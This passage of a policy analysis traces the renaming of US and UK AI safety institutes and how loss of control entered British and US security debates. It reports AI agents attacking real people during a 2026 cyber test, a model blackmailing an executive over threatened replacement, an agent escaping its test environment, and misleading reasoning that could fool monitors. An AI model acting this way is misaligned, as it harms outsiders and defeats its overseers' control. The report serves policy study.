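The word "demonstrable" could make it harder to justify work on loss of control. Evaluators can show that a current model helps a user find a software vulnerability, but many warnings about loss of control concern models that do not exist yet. But the department's list of risks begins with "such as", so CAISI could still test for autonomy if its leaders considered the danger demonstrable. CAISI also has to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. Finding a backdoor that a foreign engineer planted probably requires some of the same techniques as finding a harmful tendency that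 nobody intended.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from reducing long-term risks and holding developers accountable towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted a more favourable view, that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. There is evidence for both views. CAISI stayed inside NIST, remained the main point of contact for AI companies, and kept the voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical threats. But its public list of tasks no longer included work on autonomy and civil rights, and its work on foreign rivals was new.

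### The Action Plan

In July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January, under the title "Winning the Race". In its opening quotation, Trump calls it a "national security imperative" to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The White House web page introducing the plan also describes "a race to achieve global dominance". In his memorandum, Biden had also linked security to technological leadership, but he had said that success would depend on effective global norms as well as on American technology.

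The plan kept misuse by attackers in government policy but removed several harms to society from official guidance. It told the Commerce Department to cut references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. *White House unveils sweeping plan to "win" global AI race through deregulation* quotes this instruction alongside the plan's warning that advanced systems "may pose novel national security risks" in cyberattacks and weapons development.

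Some concern about loss of control remained in official language in 2025. The summary in *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs) among the plan's research priorities, along with evaluations and biosecurity. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, welcomed the plan's discussion of interpretability and control, and noted that it connects interpretability to the use of advanced AI in defence. Defence use gives the government a reason to study control without mentioning extinction, since a commander needs to know that a system will do what it is supposed to do. This reason is narrower than the one in Biden's 2023 order, which treated evasion of human control as a danger in its own right, but the same research could help with both problems.

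### Where "safety" survived

At Bletchley, governments promised to support an international research network on frontier AI safety. The United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security". It describes the members' shared technical work, which probably made it acceptable to governments that disagreed about the purpose of that work.

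Several national bodies did not follow the American and British example. Japan and Canada both kept their AI Safety Institutes. Canada's has the same abbreviation, CAISI, as the American centre. For a government that wants to work with both Washington and Tokyo, the choice between "safety" and "security" may matter less than whether the institutes can agree on how to test a model.

The word "safety" also remained in the title of the main international review of the science. After the Bletchley summit, ministers told the UK Parliament that Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. This became the International AI Safety Report, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Both editions cover malicious use and loss of control, both of which governments had named as dangers at Bletchley.

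## What changed when Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute?

On 14 February 2025, a few days after Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, the technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence and foreign-policy leaders. AISI is a government research body that tests frontier models, often before release, with the voluntary cooperation of the companies that build them. It is not a regulator and cannot block a product. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had founded it fifteen months before the change. Kyle, a Labour minister, promised its work "won't change".

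### The announcement and the letter

The UK government's press release on the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, attributes the new name to AISI's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples are all forms of misuse: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle likewise promised to protect citizens "from those who would look to use AI against our institutions". The release does not mention AI systems acting outside human control.

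Several parts of the announcement look like changes to the work. AISI would start a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study crimes such as making child sexual abuse images with AI. AISI's partners would include the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which is part of the Ministry of Defence. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle referred to "the changes I'm announcing today" in the sentence before he said that the work would stay the same.

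On 24 February, Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science, innovation and technology committee. Most of the letter follows the press release, but in its last substantive paragraph Kyle (2025) cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He wrote that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but that a country putting AI into its critical infrastructure could not safely ignore them. He repeated the warning the same day in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), and added that AISI would be "critical to this mission".

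Kyle told Parliament about loss of control but left it out of the press announcement. He gave no reason, but he may have thought that weapons and child abuse were easier to explain to journalists, while a committee that followed AISI's work would notice if one of its main subjects was missing.

The government also gave two accounts of AISI's past. The press release described a "reset" that made national security and protection from crime founding principles of British AI policy "from today". Kyle said in his written statement that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", and AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start.

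### What AISI was for in 2023

The founding documents support Hogarth only in part. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives AISI the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI", and lists four subjects for its first tests:

- capabilities that malicious people could use, for example in cybercrime or to acquire weapons
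- effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, manipulation and damage to democracy
- the strength of the safeguards that are supposed to prevent misuse
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to attempts to intervene

National security already had a large place in this plan. Ministers argued that only governments could run some of the tests, because they required very sensitive knowledge, and said that AISI would draw on experts from defence and national security. The partnerships Kyle announced in 2025 thus gave names and a higher profile to an existing idea. But the plan also covered bias. The UK government's November 2023 press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, describes risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. Kyle was therefore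 wrong, at least on bias, to say that the priorities had always been the same.

Freedom of speech is an odder case, because the 2023 plan does not list it as a subject for testing. The nearest items are disinformation campaigns and trust in institutions. Kyle was giving up a task that AISI had never announced, which suggests he was addressing a particular audience, possibly the new American administration. Its commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained in June 2025 of censorship "under the guise of national security". Kyle told Onwurah his department was dealing with bias and free speech elsewhere, but the programmes he named concern discrimination and the responsible adoption of AI.

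The founders defined "AI security" much more narrowly than Kyle did, as protecting AI systems from attackers who might steal, damage or disrupt them. They used "AI safety" for harms of every kind, deliberate or accidental, to anyone from an individual to the whole world, and put both within AISI's scope. Under these definitions, an AI Security Institute would do little beyond protecting model weights. Kyle meant the security of the country and its citizens, which can include almost any serious danger if a minister describes it that way. He could therefore include fraud and loss of control under the new name but leave out bias, although biased software can also harm British citizens.

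### Before and after

AISI has grown a great deal since 2023, but much of the growth began before the renaming.

| | Before February 2025 | Afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Minimise surprise to "the UK and humanity" | Give governments a scientific understanding of AI risks; develop and test mitigations | Reworded |
| Technical staff | 23 in early 2024, more than 30 by May | Over 100 by July 2026 | Grew |
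| Crime | Part of the work on misuse | A separate team; work on fraud and child abuse images | Grew |
| Loss of control | One of four subjects for testing | Tests for self-replication, sabotage and hidden abilities; grants for alignment research | Grew |
| Influence on people | Part of the work on effects on society | Studies of persuasion, voting and flattery by chatbots | Continued |
| Bias and discrimination | Planned subject for testing | Outside the remit | Stopped |

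In early 2024, the AI Safety Institute was already aiming to have 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year. The figure of over 100 comes from an AISI recruitment page that also lists alignment and control among its fields of work. The mission statement on the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page contains neither the word "safety" nor the word "security".

The budget is harder to compare. AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, in which the government had initially invested £100 million. In 2023 ministers promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade, provided AISI still needed that much public money. The press release on the renaming doesn't include a new budget, so it provides no evidence that the change brought in more money at the time.

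The Alignment Project, which began with £15 million in 2025, pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. By February 2026, when it announced its first 60 grants, new partners had raised the total to £27 million. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question, describes the project as a consortium, so the total does not measure what the British government itself spends. But the funding shows that AISI could still attract money for research on models' own behaviour after ministers renamed it.

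Adam Beaumont, then AISI's director, reported in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. This count cannot show whether testing sped up after the renaming, because it covers the whole period since 2023, including joint tests with the American institute of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024.

AISI's published research shows that its work on loss of control continued after the renaming. It lists about 25 blog posts from the year before the renaming and more than 70 from the twenty months after it. In August 2024, it announced work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, with a focus on loss of control and autonomy. In March 2025, less than a month after Kyle's speech, it set out its approach to "technical solutions for misuse and loss of control". That spring, it published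 a benchmark for self-replication. Later posts cover models that hide their abilities during tests, models that might sabotage safety research, and ways to supervise AI agents that may be working against their users. AISI also posted much more often about cyberattacks, with at least eight posts on models' cyber capabilities between February and July 2026.

Research on how AI influences people continued too. Beaumont's review mentions a study in *Science*, with more than 76,000 participants, of political persuasion by chatbots. Research on manipulation fits a security remit fairly easily, since Kyle had spoken of protecting democratic values. AISI also published work with little connection to security, such as a February 2026 pilot study of how much AI raises productivity in office tasks.

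None of the institute's blog posts, before or after February 2025, has bias or discrimination as its stated subject. The blog covers only what the institute chooses to publicise, and some of the early tests may have covered bias without getting a post of their own. On this evidence, however, Kyle cancelled a plan more than an active programme. The loss is still real, because a much larger institute might have done work on bias by now.

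The institute gave some of its old work a new description. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, presents all the institute's tests since November 2023 as covering "domains critical to national security and public safety". Many of those tests took place when it was still called the AI Safety Institute.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real people during an AISI test. The institute's response shows how it now handles dangerous behaviour that no human user asked for.

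In the test, AISI compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an AI agent has to find a protected piece of data. It ran seven models through them 122 times in total. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that companies use to block hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent took action against people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 were affected.

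In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to press one of its maintainers into accepting it. A human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being vigilant. The behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody was watching the agents as they worked. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour.

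AISI accepted part of the blame. Some task instructions were wrong and led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI also had not explicitly told the agent to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed a model with alignment training would not need to be told. These mistakes only partly explain the agent's behaviour, since it behaved the same way in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

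In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined for AISI the harder question of whether Mythos 5 had treated the maintainer as a character in the exercise. They recreated the situation without internet access and inserted evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test into the summary of earlier work that the model used as its memory. In some trials, the model continued the task while another program supplied realistic responses to its actions. In others, the researchers asked it directly whether an attack would harm anyone.

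After about four such edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when left to continue the task, it kept attacking in every trial, even after 16 edits. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 trials. The model often justified itself with bad inferences. For instance, it took a file written for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

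Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depended on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear mismatch. A newer model, Opus 5.5, did much better, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected an alignment test. They left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be reliable.

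These findings matter for supervision because a company may use a second AI system to read a model's reasoning and raise an alarm if it finds an intention to do harm. If the reasoning contains a false but innocent explanation, such as that the victims are simulated, the monitor may let the action through. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported no confirmed sabotage of safety research in four models. That result was for a different kind of behaviour, and the July incident shows that it gives little reassurance about what an agent will do in a long and difficult hacking task.

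By this report's definition, the incident was not a loss of control, because staff could stop the agents and quickly did. On Apollo Research's scale, it would be a "deviation" at most. But it is the kind of risk that Kyle had mentioned to Onwurah and left out of the press release. AISI drew the connection when it wrote that harm may arise "not only when people deliberately misuse publicly available models", but also when capable agents exceed their authority.

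AISI's later work is better evidence of its priorities than its investigation of the accident, which any laboratory would have had to carry out. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 further simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them, and in September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. When introducing the October findings, AISI (2026) treated the incident as a problem of both alignment and security. It argued that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, and that researchers still need to understand why the model tried.

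### What was the new name for?

The new name may have been a cosmetic change that protected the institute's research. The research record fits this reading well. British research on autonomous behaviour expanded, whereas the subject disappeared from the American institute's public list of tasks when that institute changed its name four months later. A minister who wanted scientists to keep studying loss of control under a government worried about growth and crime might well have chosen the word "security". But no document from February 2025 shows that Kyle had this aim, and the research might have expanded under the old name too, since the models were becoming more capable and autonomous.

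People inside the government have also described the change as real. A spokesperson quoted in SC UK's *More Than a Name* said that AISI's mandate was "now crystal clear", and the article calls the renaming a significant step. Beaumont, who joined later in 2025, wrote that AISI had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit". A shift in remit is hard to reconcile with work that "won't change". The research institute AI Now criticised the turn towards defence. The remit clearly narrowed on bias, but it grew in other areas, especially ordinary crime.

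Others saw the renaming as a message to Washington. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* linked it to Britain's refusal to sign in Paris and took both as hints that the government would follow the United States towards innovation with little regulation. The timing and the remark about free speech fit this reading. Kyle also told Parliament that American companies had "led the way in taking security risks seriously" and called on democracies to maintain their leadership in AI. But officials are very unlikely to have arranged a Home Office team and an agreement with a major AI company in the few days after Vance's speech. If the name was a signal, they had probably planned it before Paris, perhaps with the new American administration already in mind.

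The message to industry is easier to document. The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its AI could improve public services and help the economy, and Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* gave the two announcements equal prominence. The government was seeking business with a company whose models AISI tests. This could have made AISI reluctant to embarrass Anthropic, but in August 2026 it published a report that attributed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's model. Anthropic cooperated with the investigation and released its own analysis on the same day, so the episode shows that AISI can publish bad news about a willing partner, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if a company objected.

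MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that ministers announced plans in July 2026 to abolish the science and technology department and move AISI's work to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) also records Leung's appointment as security adviser to a new AI Taskforce meant to promote growth. The institute's scientists may find it easier to get a warning heard in the Cabinet Office, but the move also brings them closer to a prime minister who wants the economic benefits of AI. The institute's remit still depends on ministers. Kyle removed bias from it with a press release, and a successor could remove loss of control the same way.

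## How did loss of control enter British security policy?

British ministers named loss of control as a danger at the Bletchley summit in 2023. That autumn the science department set up a Central AI Risk Function, which works with AISI to reduce AI risks including this one, according to the House of Lords Library. But no head of a British security service gave the subject much public attention until 16 October 2025, when MI5's director general, Sir Ken McCallum, included it in his annual speech on threats to the country.

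### The MI5 speech

According to The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025), McCallum said in a speech that MI5 had spent more than a century out-innovating its "human – sometimes inhuman – adversaries". The adversaries in such speeches are usually spies and terrorists, but he said MI5 now also had to "scope out the next frontier", meaning potential future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

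He qualified the warning, mentioning the risk of "hype and scaremongering" and saying that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and was, on the whole, a tech optimist. But he said people would expect MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and AISI to be thinking already about what "defending the realm" might involve in later years. In this passage he gave no probability or date, asked for no new law, and mentioned neither extinction nor superintelligence. His caution probably made the warning more credible, and people with much stronger views soon began to quote it.

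### What peers did with it

On 8 January 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable, given McCallum's warning (Hansard, 2026). Fairfax called the advent of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" and cited the 2023 statement on extinction immediately after MI5's warning. He wanted the government to recognise superintelligence publicly as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. He also thanked ControlAI, which campaigns for such a ban, for helping him prepare the speech.

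Other peers also invoked McCallum's authority. Baroness Harding said that the fear of AI getting out of control had been "expressed by the head of MI5 no less". Baroness Foster used his word "reckless" to describe ignoring superintelligence, a subject he had not mentioned. In this debate, the security framing gave peers a respectable way to introduce the existential framing rather than replacing it.

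Baroness Kidron argued that AI would evade control because people had designed systems in which "no one is responsible". She also worried about Britain's reliance on American suppliers, citing a £240 million defence contract with the software company Palantir. These concerns are closer to passive loss of control, which a ban on superintelligence would do little to address.

Lord Leong, replying for the government, accepted none of Fairfax's three demands, but he said McCallum's remarks showed that advanced AI had become relevant to national security. He said the warning was about responsibility, not "panic or science fiction scenarios". He pointed to AISI's research and said that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, by each sector's existing regulators. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether this gave the developers of general-purpose AI "a free pass". The objection is strong for loss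 of control, because a model that escapes during a company's own tests has not yet reached any point of use.

Ministers held to this position in the following weeks. On 26 January the government declined to speculate about legislation, according to Hansard. Three days later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI in Hansard, asked about an international moratorium. Baroness Lloyd replied that AISI shared its evidence on the most serious risks with the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and other security organisations (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). She then turned to the competition frame, saying that becoming a global leader in developing and deploying AI was the way to "keep us safest of all". When Baroness Berger raised superintelligence again on 3 February, Leong told her that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant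 effects on the economy and national security, according to Hansard.

### Two registers and no definition

Ministers received written questions that month about where in government the risk was being handled, including whether loss-of-control scenarios would appear in the next National Risk Register, the public list of dangers the country prepares for. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the 2025 edition referred to the challenges of AI as a chronic risk, and that the government also covered them in a separate analysis of medium- and long-term problems. He did not promise to add the scenarios. The science department kept its own AI risk register, which included them.

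Jarvis said that the government chooses scenarios for the national register to inform emergency preparedness, so an entry there for an escaped model would give planners a specific event to prepare for, which a general reference to AI as a chronic problem does not. The department's register does contain such scenarios, but Jarvis did not say that anyone must act on them. He mentioned no legal duty attached to either listing, and neither appears to oblige AI companies to do anything.

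Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister in the science department, received two further questions, one on how the department defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition, and the other on what mechanisms coordinated preparation across government. He gave identical answers to both, saying that many experts took the possibility seriously, describing AISI's research and promising to legislate where evidence revealed serious gaps. He did not define loss of control or name a coordinating mechanism, although the Central AI Risk Function might have been a reasonable answer to the second question.

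According to the House of Lords Library, the government had already commissioned RAND to study emergency preparation for loss of control, and in July 2025 RAND recommended a clear, shared definition and criteria for detecting an incident. When Narayan referred to loss of control seven months later, he could still have meant anything from a coding assistant ignoring instructions to human extinction.

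### A bill written in the language of security

ControlAI's campaign asks the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. More than 125 British lawmakers had backed it by the end of July 2026, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* That month, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which gave the campaign a real incident to cite.

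In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel describes the supporters as recognising the threat and backing ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, so the number may include people who do not want a ban. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 people signed a letter of 11 September asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

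Sobel's arguments show the change of emphasis. In December 2025, he appealed to a duty to present voters and "those to come" in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*. By the following summer he was consistently calling superintelligence a national security threat, although he still cited the risk of extinction. On 8 September he introduced a bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for their own legislation. He told the Commons that a superintelligent system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

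The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI wrote, defines superintelligence by the harm it could do to the state, whereas most definitions compare AI with human abilities. The bill's definition covers any AI system that can seriously damage the country's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

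Under this definition, a court does not have to decide whether a machine is cleverer than people in nearly all fields. Oddly, a system that outclassed every living scientist would be legal if it posed no such threat, and a specialised hacking system that could cripple the police might be illegal even if it could do little else. The definition would also cover a weapon under a hostile government's full control, so it includes some misuse as well as loss of control.

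The draft has four main restrictions:

- Nobody may develop a superintelligent system, intentionally or recklessly, or intentionally deploy or operate one. Individuals could face life in prison, and companies a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.
- Nobody may intentionally pursue automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of developing AI without human approval at each main stage. The penalties are the same.
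- Developers must take precautions against improving a model's ability to hack, manipulate people, acquire money or create dangerous technologies on its own.
- Designated suppliers of computing power must record who uses it and for what purpose, as far as they know.

The ban on automated research would probably affect companies first, because prosecutors would not have to show that superintelligence was close. The third restriction could also apply to ordinary security work, since companies train models to find software weaknesses so they can repair them.

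The home secretary, who is also the minister responsible for MI5, would handle enforcement. If a model's dangerous abilities were approaching a level that threatened national security, the home secretary could order its developer to stop work for up to six months, and renew the order, even if the developer had broken no law. The government would have to write emergency plans involving the armed forces and intelligence services, and test them every six months. The full plans would go to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, while the rest of Parliament would see only a summary. Although Sobel was using ordinary legislation, these are the kind of powers that worried the Copenhagen School.

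### Why this security argument leads to a ban

Sobel argues that a superintelligent system would be "a threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to the country that built it as to everyone else. He rejects the view that it would be a weapon a country could wield, which often leads people to conclude that their own country should have it first. If he is right, the country that wins the race would be the first to host the threat.

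Des Browne, a former defence secretary, makes the same case in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. A nuclear weapon, he writes, is "an instrument rather than an agent", and cannot copy itself or resist being switched off. He concludes that governments should be able to agree on a ban, because no state has an interest in anybody building a technology that would strip every state of its sovereignty. In line with this argument, the draft bill's prohibitions bind the Crown, so the British state could not build a superintelligent system for its own defence. Work done wholly abroad would remain outside the law, so the draft also requires the government to seek a worldwide ban by treaty.

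Browne's argument depends on nobody being able to control such a system. A government that trusted its own engineers to control one could accept everything else Browne says about the danger and still decide to build it before its rivals. Browne says no means of control is in sight, but other governments would have to believe this too for the argument to persuade them.

Britain's position also makes the argument easier to accept. Narayan has said that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, so it would lose less from a ban than the United States or China would. The competition frame still appears in the campaign, however. Berger, who leads it for ControlAI, told Ahmed that success would also mean serious investment in Britain's own AI. She complained that the country was falling behind in AI and relied completely on American and Chinese models. A larger domestic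 industry could eventually give Britain more to lose from the ban she supports.

### The government's answer in late 2026

The government rejected the bill on the day Sobel introduced it, saying that it was not the "right approach". But it was exploring narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Bills from individual MPs seldom become law without government support, and campaigners often use them to draw attention to an issue (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026). The second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, was set for 13 November. Burnham's plans at the end of that month still did not include a ban.

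Ministers had nevertheless become much more specific about the danger. In the spring, Narayan had spoken only of what experts thought possible. The day before Sobel's speech, he told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) that AI agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended" in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI.

His case against a new law was less convincing. At the Labour conference that autumn, Narayan, who now attended cabinet, said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it had too little infrastructure and its copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who replied that Narayan was overstating the law. Developers can train on licensed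 material, and those that copy without permission will usually be sued by the owners rather than prosecuted. Copyright law also applies regardless of how dangerous a model is.

By 12 October his tone had changed. In a speech published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and called for machines that leave human beings in charge. In November a cross-party committee of MPs set out what such legislation might cover. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps, including no statutory access to models, no compulsory incident reports and no power to stop dangerous activity. The MPs also argued on economic grounds that people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust.

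Burnham went further than his predecessors in describing the risk. On 30 November he told senior MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement, which he called "a dangerous tipping point". ControlAI's draft would make this kind of automated research a crime. He had asked AISI to publish its briefing letter to him. AISI wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

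Burnham's remedy was an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to reach while Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: AI that does what people want and lets them step in, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and cited £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services. For the time being, he was asking companies to be transparent rather than requiring it. He wants every country to accept that humans must always keep control of AI, but none of his four aims would require a company to stop building a system that might take that control away.

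## How is loss of control presented to the US Congress?

While Burnham was asking AI companies to be open about dangerous incidents, some members of the US Congress wanted to require that by law and let officials order a system's shutdown. None of their bills had become law by late November 2026. In two national security hearings in 2023 and 2025, loss of control was a minor topic compared with terrorism and competition with China. Loss of control remained a forecast until July 2026, when two OpenAI models got out of a test and broke into another company's systems.

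### Weapons first

*Advanced Technology* (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2023), the transcript of a subcommittee hearing on 19 September 2023, is mostly about people who might use new technologies as weapons. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, warned about cheap drones, engineered pathogens and forged media. Jeff Alstott of RAND expected AI to keep lowering the barriers until a single person could cause a pandemic that killed millions.

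The chair, Democratic senator Maggie Hassan, also raised a concern closer to loss of control. She worried that powerful systems, such as future ones that manage critical infrastructure, "might behave in unintended ways", and she wanted hardware that would run only safe AI. Dewey Murdick, who led Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, replied that nobody yet had a clear idea of how to build such hardware. He thought the government should watch for signs of superintelligence, but said of "Skynet", the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, "I think we got some time there." He considered it more urgent to collect reports of harms that were already happening.

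Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked who in government should be in charge. Alstott answered that existing departments could deal with most uses of AI, but none had clear authority to stop somebody from deploying a system that would predictably kill millions of people. He suggested giving that authority to an independent agency or to the Department of Homeland Security, Commerce or Energy. Legislators have since proposed something close to each of these four options.

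In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for federal oversight of the most capable AI models. It focused on the misuse of models to help carry out biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear attacks. Committees, agencies and laws already existed to deal with these dangers.

### Two races

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party exists to examine competition with China, so it was an unlikely place for a discussion of AI escaping human control. Its hearing of 25 June 2025 was subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by saying the country was in "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre.

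The witness Mark Beall had helped to launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and now worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He told the committee that the United States was in two races. One was the familiar contest with China for economic, military and political advantage. The other was the race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of very advanced systems.

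For the contest with China, Beall recommended much of what the committee already wanted, including an end to chip smuggling, less regulation, and a military that AI would make "twice as lethal at half the cost". For the other race, he asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure "loss of control risk and weaponization risk". If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he said, the United States should consider narrow talks with China about safeguards, provided each side could verify what the other was doing.

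Beall was therefore asking members to add a second concern without giving anything up. But the two races can conflict. He wanted the country to win the first through "deregulation and acceleration", and faster development leaves less time to learn how to control the result. Later in the hearing, he partly addressed this by arguing that a country's speed relative to its rival matters as well as its absolute speed. If export controls slow China down, American companies can be more careful and still stay ahead. That depends on the controls being effective, however, and Beall himself cited an estimate that smugglers had taken 100,000 advanced chips into China in the previous year.

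Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that winning the AI race was necessary but not sufficient, because people could misuse powerful AI and because AI systems could do things their creators did not intend. As evidence of the second problem, he described an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude Opus 4 model work as an assistant at a fictional company. The model had access to emails implying that an executive would soon replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, it threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly in tests, but that nobody had yet seen this behavior in the real world.

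Clark then concluded, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." This does not follow from the experiment, which was about an American model. His point about the Chinese company DeepSeek was that its models lacked safeguards against misuse. He was confident about managing the problem at home mainly because American companies were willing to test their models and publish the results. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, and the export controls he recommended would hold those developers back.

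Still, the argument let him present evidence of a misbehaving American model to a committee that had met to talk about China. He asked for federal capacity to test for behaviour like the blackmail, and wanted CAISI to do the testing. Three weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had left autonomous behaviour off CAISI's public list of tasks.

### How members responded

Four of the 14 members who questioned the witnesses raised the possibility of AI systems acting against people's wishes. Two were Democrats and two were Republicans.

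Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played what he said was a clip from *The Matrix* and described it as people fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He then turned immediately to China's push to dominate AGI. He also said that nobody should release an American or a Chinese system until "we know it is safe", and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to follow human values and obey laws that apply to people.

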